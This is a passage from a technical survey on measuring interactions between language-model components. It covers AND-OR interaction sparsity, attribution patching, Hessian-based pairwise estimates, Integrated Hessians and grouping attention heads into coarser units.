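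In either case, the researcher can test the reported interactions directly. Measuring the excess joint effect of the 50 strongest pairs in the otherwise intact model takes at most 151 runs: 50 joint ablations, up to 100 single ablations and one run with nothing ablated. At 1.7 seconds each, that is about four minutes. A pair that interacts strongly in the surrogate but not in this test may still matter when other heads are also ablated, but it doesn't explain how the intact model responds to losing those two heads. The test can't find interactions that the surrogate missed.

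## Testing the claim that networks encode few AND-OR interactions

SPEX and similar methods work only if a network has few large interactions. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that well-trained networks usually meet this condition. The group mostly studies interactions between parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt or the patches of an image. It claims that for any input, a short list of AND and OR terms reproduces the network's output on every masked version of that input.

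The AND terms are Möbius coefficients, which count only when all of their words are present. In "It is raining cats and dogs", the last four words might form an AND term that makes the model expect heavy rain. The OR terms are coefficients of the OR expansion, which count when at least one of their words is present. In a film review, "boring" and "disappointing" might form such a term. With S as the set of words left unmasked, the claim is:

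v(S) = v(∅) + sum of AND(T) over all T that lie entirely in S + sum of OR(T) over all T with at least one member in S

The claim has two parts, exact matching and sparsity, and they need very different support.

### Exact matching holds for any function

The group proves the first part, which it calls "universal matching". But if the sum includes every term, the match holds for any function, because the Möbius expansion alone can reproduce any set of outputs, including random numbers. We therefore learn nothing about the network from an exact match, but we do learn something from how few terms are enough for a good one.

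A short list of large terms doesn't guarantee a good match either. Suppose a researcher drops 970 terms, each at most 5% as large as the largest term. If they all had the same sign, the error on the full input could reach 48 times the largest term. In practice many of the dropped terms cancel out, but the researcher still has to measure how well the kept terms fit the network's output.

### The conditions of the sparsity theorem

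Ren and colleagues prove a limit on the number of large AND terms. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all masks that leave m of the n words present. The theorem has three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M words.
- ū(m) never falls as m increases. On average, the model becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
- Confidence does not collapse under masking. For some constant p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m. With p = 1, half of the words must keep at least half of the full effect, and with p = 1.5 at least 35%.

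These averages are connected to the interactions. Let A(k) be the sum of all AND terms of order k. A mask with m words present contains C(m, k) sets of size k, so:

ū(m) = sum over k of C(m, k) × A(k) / C(n, k)

The averages therefore determine every A(k). Under the second and third conditions, the averages lie between 0 and n^p × ū(1), and by the theorem A(k) grows no faster than n^(p + δ). Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, restate the limit with a single exponent, which they report as 1.9 to 2.2 in practice.

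The conditions don't fix that exponent in advance, because δ depends on the network's interactions. It can be large, since a small irregularity in the averages implies large sums at high orders. Suppose that ten words have a total effect of 1 and that the average rises by 0.1 per word, except that ū(2) is 0.22 instead of 0.20 and ū(6) is about 0.596 instead of 0.600. These averages meet all three conditions with M = 9 and p = 1.2, yet the order-five terms sum to about −50.

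A network can also be sparse without meeting the conditions. A two-component AND network has a single AND term, but it violates the third condition for every p because one component alone has no effect.

### The cancellation factor

A limit on A(k) is a limit on a sum, and a sum can be small even if it has many large terms of opposite sign. Ren and colleagues describe this with a factor η(k), the sum of the order-k terms divided by the sum of their absolute values. For 100 terms of +1 and 99 terms of −1, η is 1/199. The number of order-k terms with an absolute value of at least τ is then at most:

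|A(k)| / (τ × |η(k)|)

This limit becomes very high if the terms nearly cancel, which the theory doesn't rule out. Ren and colleagues point out that the limit stays far below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small.

The definition of η creates a further difficulty. Calculating η(k) requires every term of order k, and these are the terms the theorem is supposed to limit. A(k)/η(k) is the sum of their absolute values, so the inequality states that a list can't contain more entries of size τ or more than that sum divided by τ, which is true of any list of numbers. The theorem predicts sparsity only if there is a separate reason to expect little cancellation.

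So far that reason is empirical. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) measured a version of η that combines all orders and both kinds of term. For language models, it averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 in 96.6% of samples. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 in 86.9% of samples.

Some groups of interactions in real models cancel much more than that. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions while they fine-tuned language models, in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. The interactions that disappeared, mostly within the first 1,000 training steps, had positive and negative effects that cancelled almost completely. Hardly any of them appeared in other models. The researchers regard these interactions as noise, which seems reasonable, but each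 one still counts towards the number of terms.

### Results for ten words at a time

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on three language models and 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each model read about the first 30 words of a passage and predicted the next word. The score was the log odds of that word, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They chose ten meaningful words per passage as the variables, left the other words in place and ran each model on all 1,024 ways of masking the ten. They counted an AND term as salient if it was more than 5% as large as the largest term for that passage.

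| Model | Passages that meet the second condition | Average number of salient terms | Average limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184 |

The real counts were about a sixth of the limits and at most 5% of the 1,024 possible terms. They varied a lot between passages, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B. Passages that violated the second condition had more salient terms, 43 to 80 on average, but these were still a small minority of the possible terms. The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5.

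In this experiment, the first condition excluded only one of the 1,024 sets, the one with all ten words, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9. They also left out passages where the predicted word was a common one like "the", or where the ten words together raised the log odds by less than a threshold between 1 and 3. The results therefore describe fairly confident predictions of meaningful words.

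### Splitting the output into AND and OR parts

An OR over many words has one OR term but a huge number of AND terms, so the group's other papers usually extract both kinds. For each mask, they split the output into two parts:

v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + g(S)

v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − g(S)

The AND terms come from the first part and the OR terms from the second. For each mask, g(S) can take any value because it cancels when the two parts are added. The method uses the values of g that minimise the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR terms. This tends to make many terms zero.

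Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, show that the split is ambiguous. Their example is a function of five variables:

AND(1, 2, 3) + AND(2, 3) + AND(3, 4) + OR(4, 5)

The function has four terms, including OR(4, 5). Since OR(4, 5) equals variable 4 plus variable 5 minus AND(4, 5), the function can also be written as six AND terms and no OR term. The L1 norm is 4 for the first version and 6 for the second, so in this case the method would select the first.

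In other cases the L1 norm can't decide. In a network with two components that each add 1 to the output, two descriptions fit equally well:

| Components intact | Output | Two single terms | One AND and one OR term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |

Both descriptions have two terms and an L1 norm of 2, but the components don't interact at all in the first and interact in two ways in the second. Any mixture of the two, such as half of each, also has an L1 norm of 2. More measurements can't help choose between them, because the table already contains every output.

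The ambiguity is severe in trained networks. Chen, Lou and colleagues extracted terms twice from the same model and sentence, starting g from different random values each time. They used two sizes of BERT, an older language model, trained to classify film reviews. The two runs shared 10.9% of their 100 largest AND terms for the smaller model and 17.8% for the larger one. For OR terms, the overlap was 16.2% and 20.9%. Two lists of 100 sets drawn at random from the 1,024 subsets of ten words would share 9.8% on average.

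The paper attributes the disagreement to different local minima, but the L1 norm is convex in g, so every local minimum is also a global one. The runs must therefore have reached different solutions with the same minimum norm, as in the example with two components, or stopped before reaching a minimum. In both cases, the terms from a single run do not reliably show which interactions the network has.

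### Using several models to choose the split

Chen, Lou and colleagues address the problem by extracting terms from several models at once, all trained for the same task. For each set of words, the main penalty applies only to the largest effect that set has in any model. Once a set has a large effect in one model, including it in the others adds little to the total penalty, so the method favours terms that the models share. A smaller penalty on all terms keeps the lists short.

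In one example, two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest terms, compared with 16 when each model had its own split. The overlap was also higher in the paper's tests on larger language models and image classifiers. Some of this increase comes from the method itself, which searches for splits that make the models agree. Applying the method to models trained for unrelated tasks would show how much agreement it creates by itself.

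The group still considers sensitivity to the split a problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* that it makes comparisons between models unstable, and they too extract terms from two models jointly. Joint extraction makes the choice of split less arbitrary, but adding a third model could change it again.

### How well a short list fits

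Zhang, Ren and Lou extended the evidence to newer models, including language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four image classifiers and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional objects. They chose nine or ten variables per input and extracted both AND and OR terms. The average number of salient terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model, compared with 2,048 possible terms for ten variables. The counts did not change much with model size.

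They then kept only the 100 largest terms, added a constant, and compared the resulting sums with the network's outputs on all masks. The R² was 0.997. If the 1,024 outputs were instead random numbers from a normal distribution, their 100 largest Fourier coefficients would give an R² of only about 0.43.

This is the group's best evidence for sparsity. However, it measures compression rather than prediction, because the terms came from the same outputs they had to fit. It also doesn't show how much the interactions contribute. If the words mostly acted independently, ten single-word terms would give a high R², so it would be useful to report the R² of those terms alone.

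The result largely avoids the problem of the ambiguous split because it requires only that some short list fits, and several different lists can fit equally well. The evidence that some short list is sufficient is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular list. Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND-OR terms are only one possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

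The paper also replaces the theorem's limit on order with two other conditions: the average output must rise with the number of unmasked variables, and its slope must change only gradually. It also allows a small error ε in how the terms reproduce each output, set at 2% of the average effect of the whole input. This error allowance would cover the irregularity of 0.02 in the earlier example. The number of terms larger than ε is then at most M / (η × ε), where M is now the smallest total of the per-order sums that fits the averages.

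This limit is fairly loose. If the whole input has an effect of 1, M can't be much below 1. With ε = 0.02, the limit is at least about 130 terms for the average language-model η of 0.376, and about 500 if η is 0.1. The measured counts are well below these values, and the theory doesn't yet explain why.

### Transfer across inputs and models

If the terms reflect something the network has learned, they should recur across inputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou compiled the 100 most common salient terms from 50 face images, each divided into nine parts such as the nose and the mouth. This list covered 83.0% of the salient terms in an average image. The figure was 68.7% for 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes, also divided into nine parts.

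These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Nine parts form only 36 pairs, so a list of 100 terms has room for every part and every pair, plus dozens of other terms. If most salient terms are low-order, images will share many of them even when the network processes the images differently. The researchers also tested the list on the same images they used to compile it.

A more convincing experiment used two image classifiers with the same architecture, trained on separate halves of a dataset. A term counted as shared if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. More than 70% of the total strength of first-order terms was shared, compared with about 33% for sixth-order terms. Language models from different developers also overlapped most in first- and second-order terms, although the test used only next words that both models ranked first.

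Training seems to create much of this sparse, low-order structure, so it is not just a consequence of the algebra. Ren, Zhang and colleagues found that medium-order interactions dominate in untrained networks. Early training removes most of them and strengthens the low-order ones. Higher-order interactions then gradually return at about the time the network starts to overfit.

### Thresholds and noise removal

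One further objection to the settings in the group's papers is that the threshold is 5% of the largest term, so a single very large term can push many others below it. Ren and colleagues reply that most terms below the threshold are really zero. Each term is calculated by adding and subtracting many outputs, so they consider a tiny non-zero value an unlikely coincidence.

Effects that multiply are a counterexample. If each of ten words multiplies the output by 1.3, starting from 1, every AND term of order k equals 0.3^k. The terms therefore shrink steadily with order, from 0.3 to 0.09, 0.027 and 0.0081, without any coincidence. A threshold of 5% of the largest term keeps 175 terms and drops 848. The dropped terms together account for about a fifth of the ten words' effect.

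The group's later papers use a better threshold, 2% or 3% of the average effect of the whole input, which makes the count much less sensitive to a single large term. The R² of the short list is also a more direct check on whether the dropped terms matter.

Noise removal raises a similar issue because it can remove high-order terms that would otherwise look large. Ren and colleagues let the method adjust each output by up to 4% of the whole input's effect, since errors in the outputs add up in high-order terms. An order-five term combines 32 outputs, so these adjustments can change it by up to 128% of that effect.

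Removing noise does little harm to output predictions, since the remaining terms still match every output to within 4%. It matters more for the claim that networks have almost no high-order interactions, because the measurements Ren and colleagues offer as support were also taken after noise removal.

### From ten words to a thousand components

All these experiments vary only a few parts of the input. Chen, Lou and colleagues state that their explanations cover only the chosen words, with the rest of the sentence held fixed. When they varied every token in 15-token sentences, the salient terms still matched the outputs well. Ren and colleagues found sparse interactions in images of handwritten digits whether the patches were 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide.

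The claim is harder to judge for larger numbers of variables. If everything else stayed the same, going from 10 variables to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would multiply a limit that grows as n^1.9 by about 6,600. A limit of around 200 terms would become 1.3 million, which is a tiny fraction of all subsets but more than twice the number of pairs of heads. The theorem would therefore allow every pair of heads to interact.

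Ren and colleagues also list cases in which they don't expect sparse AND terms:

- *Noise*: random errors in the outputs make most high-order terms non-zero.
- *Wide ORs*: a network may recognise the sky from any one of many blue patches. Including OR terms solves this.
- *Parity*: they trained a small network to judge whether ten binary digits contain an odd number of ones. Its p was between 9.9 and 19.7, far above the values for language models.
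- *Periodic functions*: one example is the sine of the sum of the inputs.

They consider such cases unusual for classification. Components, however, may interact in other patterns that are hard to describe briefly. Suppose a behaviour persists if at least six of eleven backup heads are intact. Describing this takes 1,024 terms with AND alone or OR alone, though a mixture might need fewer.

Li and colleagues treat the network as a whole and contrast this approach with mechanistic interpretability. The group doesn't claim to explain components. The algebra works equally well for attention heads, but the evidence comes from words and image patches, so it doesn't show that heads have few interactions.

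A researcher can at least check whether the conditions on the averages hold for heads. Ren and colleagues suggest sampling some masks for each number of unmasked variables. For GPT-2 small, sampling 100 masks for each number of intact heads would take about 14,300 measurements. These averages would not determine η, which depends on the individual terms.

On maths problems, the two universal heads of Llama-3.1-8B would make the third condition harder to meet. Only about a quarter of the masks that ablate half of all heads leave both intact, so the average effect would fall to about a quarter or less. This would require p to be at least 2, higher than the values Ren and colleagues found for words.

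## Estimating pairwise interactions from second derivatives

The methods so far treat the model as a black box that returns one score for each mask. But researchers have the weights, so they can calculate at once how the score would respond to a small change in each activation. Attribution patching, a popular shortcut, uses this to estimate the effects of single components, and an extension of it estimates the interaction of every pair.

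### Attribution patching

Let δ be the change that activation patching makes to a component's activation. If δ is small, the change in the score is roughly the slope of the score times δ:

change in score ≈ g · δ

Here g is the gradient, the slope for each dimension of the activation. A backward pass, the calculation also used in training, computes the gradients for all components together. Scoring every component therefore takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are (*AtP*, 2024).

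Attribution patching does not capture interactions, because it approximates the score as a linear function of the activations. The predicted effect of patching two components is therefore always the sum of their predicted separate effects. Suppose a network's score is the product of two activations, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other. Attribution patching correctly predicts that patching either component alone lowers the score by 1, but it predicts that patching both lowers it by 2, when the actual drop is 1.

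### The pairwise term

A second-order Taylor estimate adds the curvature of the score. For components i and j it is:

joint change ≈ g_i · δ_i + g_j · δ_j + ½ δ_i · H_ii δ_i + ½ δ_j · H_jj δ_j + δ_i · H_ij δ_j

H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, and its block H_ij describes how the gradient at i changes as j moves. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) splits the effect of hiding several parts of an image into the same three kinds of term. The first four terms also appear in the separate effects of i and j, so they cancel when we subtract those. Only the last remains, with its sign reversed because the excess joint effect counts losses:

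excess(i, j) ≈ −δ_i · H_ij δ_j

In the product network, the mixed derivative is 1 and both changes are −1, so the estimate is −1, the correct value for an AND. If the output is a + b − ab instead, the mixed derivative is −1 and the estimate is +1, which is correct for an OR even though both gradients are zero at the intact model.

The terms with H_ii and H_jj come from each component's own curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses them to correct single-component scores. Own curvature can also make an attribution score inaccurate, so an inaccurate score is not evidence that two patched components interact.

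### The cost of covering every pair

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads with 64 dimensions each, so the full Hessian for all of them has about 85 million entries. Researchers can multiply this Hessian by a chosen vector without computing the whole matrix. For component i, they compute the gradient in a form that can be differentiated again, take its dot product with δ_i, and run a second backward pass from the result. This pass returns a Hessian-vector product, which contains H_ji δ_i for every other component j. The dot product of H_ji δ_i with δ_j is the estimated interaction between i and j.

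According to Zhang and Wang, one Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as three backward passes. Measuring all the pair terms takes n products, since each product covers a whole row of pairs, although they write that it would take on the order of n². For 144 heads, n products are equivalent to about 430 backward passes per prompt. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about 860 forward passes, a twelfth of the 10,296 needed to ablate every pair jointly.

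The saving grows in proportion to n. For the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, with 120 prompts and the speed assumed earlier, the products would take about 54 days on one GPU instead of 5,700 years. This estimate excludes memory use, which could be a problem because the second backward pass needs the intermediate results of the first.

A single Hessian-vector product can also include the changes of all components at once. It gives one number per component, which is the component's own curvature plus the sum of its interactions with all the others. This takes very little compute, but positive and negative interactions cancel in the sum.

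### Components in series

The formula needs care when one component feeds into another. Suppose component 1 outputs 1, component 2 copies it, and the score is component 2's output. Zero-ablating either component lowers the score by 1, and so does ablating both, so the excess is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. But the network is linear, so all its second derivatives are zero.

The discrepancy arises because the derivative corresponds to adding a fixed shift to each activation and recomputing the later layers, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes. In the example, shifting component 1 by −1 already lowers component 2 to 0, and the second shift lowers it to −1, so the predicted joint loss is 2. Real patching would set component 2 to 0 regardless of what it received from component 1.

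The derivative of the shifted model thus includes component 2's response to component 1, and any change in the later layers' sensitivity that follows from it. It leaves out the fact that overwriting component 2 erases that response. To include it, researchers can give each component a switch t that blends its freshly computed activation with the replacement:

activation = (1 − t) × computed value + t × replacement

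The score in the example becomes (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂). Its mixed derivative with respect to the switches is 1, which gives the correct excess of −1. For an earlier component i and a later component j, using switches adds one term to the estimate:

excess(i, j) ≈ −δ_i · H_ij δ_j + g_j · r_ij

Here r_ij is the first-order change in j's activation from patching i, and H_ij includes j's response. A Hessian-vector product with respect to the switches automatically includes both terms.

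*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* uses a similar construction for ablating parts of two layers. It gradually removes part of each layer's output, and computes what to remove from the later layer after the earlier removal has changed that layer's input. This correction isn't necessary when two signals enter the same component side by side. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) analyse that case in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and show that the error of the pairwise formula shrinks with the cube of the size of the changes.

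### The exact interaction is an average curvature

The Taylor estimate uses the curvature at one point, the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact version for INT, the interaction between a component and its bypass. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the component and the bypass between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The residual stream is the sum of the component and the bypass, so its values in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram. Each point inside the parallelogram corresponds to moving the component by a fraction s of δ_M and the bypass by a fraction t of δ_B.

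The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice:

1. With the bypass clean, the component's effect is the integral of the score's slope as s goes from 0 to 1. With the bypass corrupted, it is the same integral along the opposite side of the parallelogram.
2. INT is the difference between these two effects. The slope differs between the two sides only because of the curvature between them, so the difference is an integral of the mixed second derivative over t as well.

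Since δ_M and δ_B are constant, they can come out of the integral:

INT = δ_M · H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram, so INT is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. *Cross-Layer Interaction* derives the corresponding double integral for two layers.

Such bounds are hard to use as estimates because they can be far too high. *Cross-Layer Interaction* calculates an upper bound on the curvature of a normalisation layer followed by an MLP, using only the weights and the size of the residual stream. The curvature did not exceed this bound at any of 1,200 points sampled in small trained networks, but the bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature in the samples. A bound on how strongly one attention head responds to a single earlier token held at all 12 sites tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but the version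 that uses only the weights was typically about 170,000 times too high.

### When the curvature is somewhere else

A single point can be a poor guide to the average. Consider a version of the OR network in which a and b are the two activations:

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

The output is 1 at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (0, 0), so the excess joint effect is +1. The function is constant around (1, 1) and equals a + b around (0, 0). It bends only on the line a + b = 1, so all second derivatives are zero at both points, and the estimate is 0 whether the researcher starts from the intact or the ablated model.

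Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that this affects every network built from ReLU functions, max(0, x), because such networks are piecewise linear. Their solution is to replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, after training. Language models mostly use smooth functions already, but smoothness alone doesn't solve the problem. If SoftPlus with a sharpness of 10 replaces the maximum in the example, the different estimates are:

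| Method | Estimated excess |
|---|---|
| Second derivative at the intact model | 0.0005 |
| Second derivative at the ablated model | 0.0005 |
| Second derivative halfway between them | 2.5 |
| Average second derivative over a 5 × 5 grid | 0.88 |
| Change in b's attribution score when a is ablated | 0.50 |
| Four runs of the network | 0.86 |

The grid works, but it requires 25 second derivatives for a single pair. The four runs give the exact average without any second derivatives, and three of those runs can be reused for other pairs. A researcher who needs an accurate value for one pair therefore has little reason to estimate it from second derivatives.

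The method in the row for b's attribution score is a useful compromise because it uses the full change in the ablated component and a straight-line estimate only for the other. Janizek and colleagues describe a method from genomics, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, that changes one input and records how the other inputs' scores change. For components, this means ablating each one in turn and repeating attribution patching. This takes one forward and one backward pass per component, about half the compute of a Hessian-vector product.

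This kind of saturation can occur in at least two places in a transformer. One is the softmax that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes in the scores. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. In that paper's measurements, however, patching a whole state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in attention.

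Second derivatives can also underestimate interactions that pass through normalisation layers. These layers divide the residual stream by its size, and their curvature falls at least as fast as the inverse square of that size. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the stream in the direction used to compute the score, and the rest of the stream has a size of 1 in a perpendicular direction. If the heads' total is x, the score is x / √(x² + 1). Removing one head lowers the score from 0.986 to 0.949, and removing both lowers it to 0, so the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.91. The second derivative at the intact model gives an estimate of 0.02 for this excess, and ablating one head before computing the other's attribution score raises the estimate only to 0.08.

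Backup heads are a likely place for such failures, so the method is weakest for the interactions that single ablations also miss.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues address saturation by averaging over a path. They start from *Integrated Gradients*, which scores an input by multiplying its change from a baseline by its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The score is itself a function of the inputs, so they apply the method to it a second time, which gives the effect of input j on the importance of input i:

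Γ(i, j) = δ_i δ_j × average of αβ × H_ij(baseline + αβ × δ)

The average is over all α and β between 0 and 1, and δ is now the actual input minus the baseline. These *Integrated Hessians*, together with a self-term for each input, sum to the total change in the output.

Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network trained to compute XOR, whose output is flat around all four possible inputs. The ordinary Hessian is therefore zero there, but Integrated Hessians detects that the two inputs cancel each other out. The method also scales better than measuring pairs directly. With 500 inputs and 1,000 samples, they estimated that even a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

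Integrated Hessians estimates a different quantity from the excess joint effect. If the mixed derivative is constant, the factor αβ averages ¼, so Γ(i, j) is a quarter of the interaction measured with four runs. Γ(j, i) is another quarter, and the remaining half goes into the self-terms. In the example with the maximum, the size of Γ(i, j) is 0.17 instead of 1.

Integrated Hessians can also miss an interaction completely, because all inputs move together along its path. Suppose the output is 2 × max(0, a − b − 0.5), which is 1 if component a is intact and b is ablated, and 0 in the other three states. This is a simple model of a backup that becomes active only when b is missing. The excess is +1, but a equals b along the whole path, so the function stays flat and Integrated Hessians returns 0.

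### Tests against real patching

For single components, first-order estimates can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with real patching for a model's connections and found an R² of 0.27. Zhang and Wang tested whether adding each component's own curvature improves the estimates. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. For the last column, they split the patch into five steps and recomputed the curvature at each.

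| Model and task | Prompts | First order | Second order | Second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 50 | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 280 | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 55 | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The second-order term usually reduced the error, but it made little difference for factual recall, and in Pythia-410M it more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for the expansion. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function is almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature that matters for the correction, so computing the correction requires differentiating through the whole rest of the network.

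These results concern each component's own curvature, and neither Zhang and Wang nor Tan and colleagues compare the mixed term with a real joint ablation. *Cross-Layer Interaction* measures joint ablations but does not compute the second derivative at the intact model. In five small transformers trained on an artificial task, it ablated 18 sets of components that each spanned several layers, using 80 prompt pairs per set. Across the 1,440 measurements, the median size of the interaction between layers was 0.59 logits. The median total gap between the real score and a prediction from the components' direct contributions was smaller, at 0.30 logits, because interactions between layers often cancelled other errors in the prediction.

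The same paper measured three pairs, each with an attention head and an MLP layer, in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using one IOI example per pair. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the two separate effects combined. The paper found no simple rule for predicting the sign of the interaction from the separate effects, and three pairs would be too few to establish one.

The mixed term has some indirect support. For six IOI heads, INT grew roughly in proportion to distance, which suggests that the average curvature changed little as the heads moved. But the bypass made its full change each time, so the result doesn't show that the curvature at the intact model is a good substitute. A direct test would be easy to run because Vaidyanathan and colleagues list measured interactions for 44 pairs of IOI heads and six pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, each averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs.

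### Using the estimates as a filter

Until such tests exist, second derivatives are best for choosing which pairs to measure. They are most promising when the prompts are similar, so that the changes are small, and when there are too many pairs to ablate. For the heads of GPT-2 small, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate all 10,296 interactions with 144 Hessian-vector products per prompt, using switches so that the estimates cover heads in series.
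2. Select the 500 pairs with the largest estimates, and 200 others at random.
3. Measure all 700 directly on new prompts, which takes at most 845 runs per prompt.

With the same number of prompts in both stages, this takes about a sixth as much compute as measuring every pair. The random pairs provide an estimate of how many large interactions the filter misses. If none of the 200 has a large interaction, with 95% confidence at most about 1.5% of the unselected pairs do. That could still be almost 150 pairs, so finding none doesn't rule out a few important backups. Also measuring pairs that are likely to be backups for other reasons, such as heads that attend to the same tokens, would reduce this risk.

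The direct measurements might also help to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that attribution patching tends to make similar errors for the same component across prompts. By learning these errors from a few exact measurements, they reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. They tested this only for single components, and a pair's error may not recur across prompts if it depends mostly on how saturated the model is on a particular prompt.

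## Grouping components into coarser units

Filtering still requires scoring every pair of heads, but researchers can reduce the number of components by ablating heads in groups. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests searching for circuits among units larger than single neurons for this reason. GPT-2 small's 144 heads are in 12 attention layers, which form 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets. Ablating every subset of layers takes fewer than half as many measurements as ablating every pair of heads, and it measures the interactions between layers at every order. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is feasible only for low orders, because its 32 attention layers form 496 pairs but 4.3 billion subsets.

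### The interaction between two groups

Treating a group as one component means ablating all of its members or none. Game theorists merge players in the same way. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) describes the Merge Shapley value, the Shapley value that a group receives after its members merge into a single player.

The excess joint effect of two groups G and H with no members in common has the usual definition:

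excess(G, H) = loss(G and H) − loss(G) − loss(H)

Each loss adds up excess(T) over every non-empty subset T of the ablated components, so the first loss includes every set of components from the two groups. Subtracting loss(G) removes the sets that lie entirely in G, and subtracting loss(H) removes those entirely in H. This leaves:

excess(G, H) = sum of excess(T) over all T with at least one member in G and one in H

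If G contains components 1 and 2 and H contains component 3, the sum is excess(1, 3) + excess(2, 3) + excess(1, 2, 3). If G and H are two layers of 12 heads each, the sum has 16.8 million terms, of which only 144 involve just two heads.

Because the sum includes higher-order terms, measuring groups can reveal interactions that measuring pairs misses. In the three-component OR network, every pair has an excess of 0, but the excess between {1, 2} and {3} is +1.

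### What grouping hides

A sum can also be zero when its terms are not. Suppose a network outputs OR(1, 3) + AND(2, 4), so that components 1 and 3 have an excess of +1 and components 2 and 4 have an excess of −1. Ablating {1, 2} lowers the output by 1, ablating {3, 4} lowers it by 1, and ablating both groups lowers it by 2. The groups therefore appear independent. Other partitions give different results:

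| Groups | Excess between them | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0 | The two interactions cancel |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0 | The two interactions cancel |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0 | Each interaction is inside a group |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | +1 | Only the OR spans both groups |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | −1 | Only the AND spans both groups |

An interaction inside a group becomes part of that group's own loss. For example, ablating components 1 and 3 together lowers the output by 1, although ablating either one alone has no effect. Comparing the group's loss with the sum of its members' separate losses can reveal such an interaction, but this takes one more measurement per member. *Technical Note* (2020) likewise treats a coalition of players as a single player and describes a separate measure for the interactions inside it.

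Cancellation is a realistic concern in GPT-2 small. Layer 10 contains the negative name mover L10H7, which has a positive excess with the S-inhibition head L8H6. Layer 10 also contains heads that copy the correct name, and these should have a negative excess with L8H6 because they depend on its signal. Measuring layers 8 and 10 as single units adds these positive and negative interactions together.

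### Choosing the groups

**Grouping by layer** requires only knowledge of the architecture, and the measured effects can't influence the choice of groups. But heads in the same layer may do unrelated or opposing things. Ablating a whole layer is also a large change, and *AtP* cites a suggestion that gradient estimates may be worse for such coarse components.

A researcher can group components by functional role, for example by putting all name movers in one group and all backups in another, but this requires an existing circuit study. The grouping can also be circular. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers, so a positive excess between the two groups partly follows from how they chose the groups.

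Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of backups using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it, then separated the three with the largest direct contributions from five with small ones. The three were exactly the known name movers, and three of the five were known backups. When they ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of the five rose by 0.187, compared with 0.047 for control heads from the same layers. So the backup relationship is not just a product of the original labels.

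**By similarity of activations.** *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) measured how strongly each head focused on a single token across 2,000 inputs, and clustered heads whose focus varied together. This requires no ablations, so the groups don't depend on the effects they are meant to explain. Xu still used prior knowledge, in the form of labels of the heads' functions, to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test.

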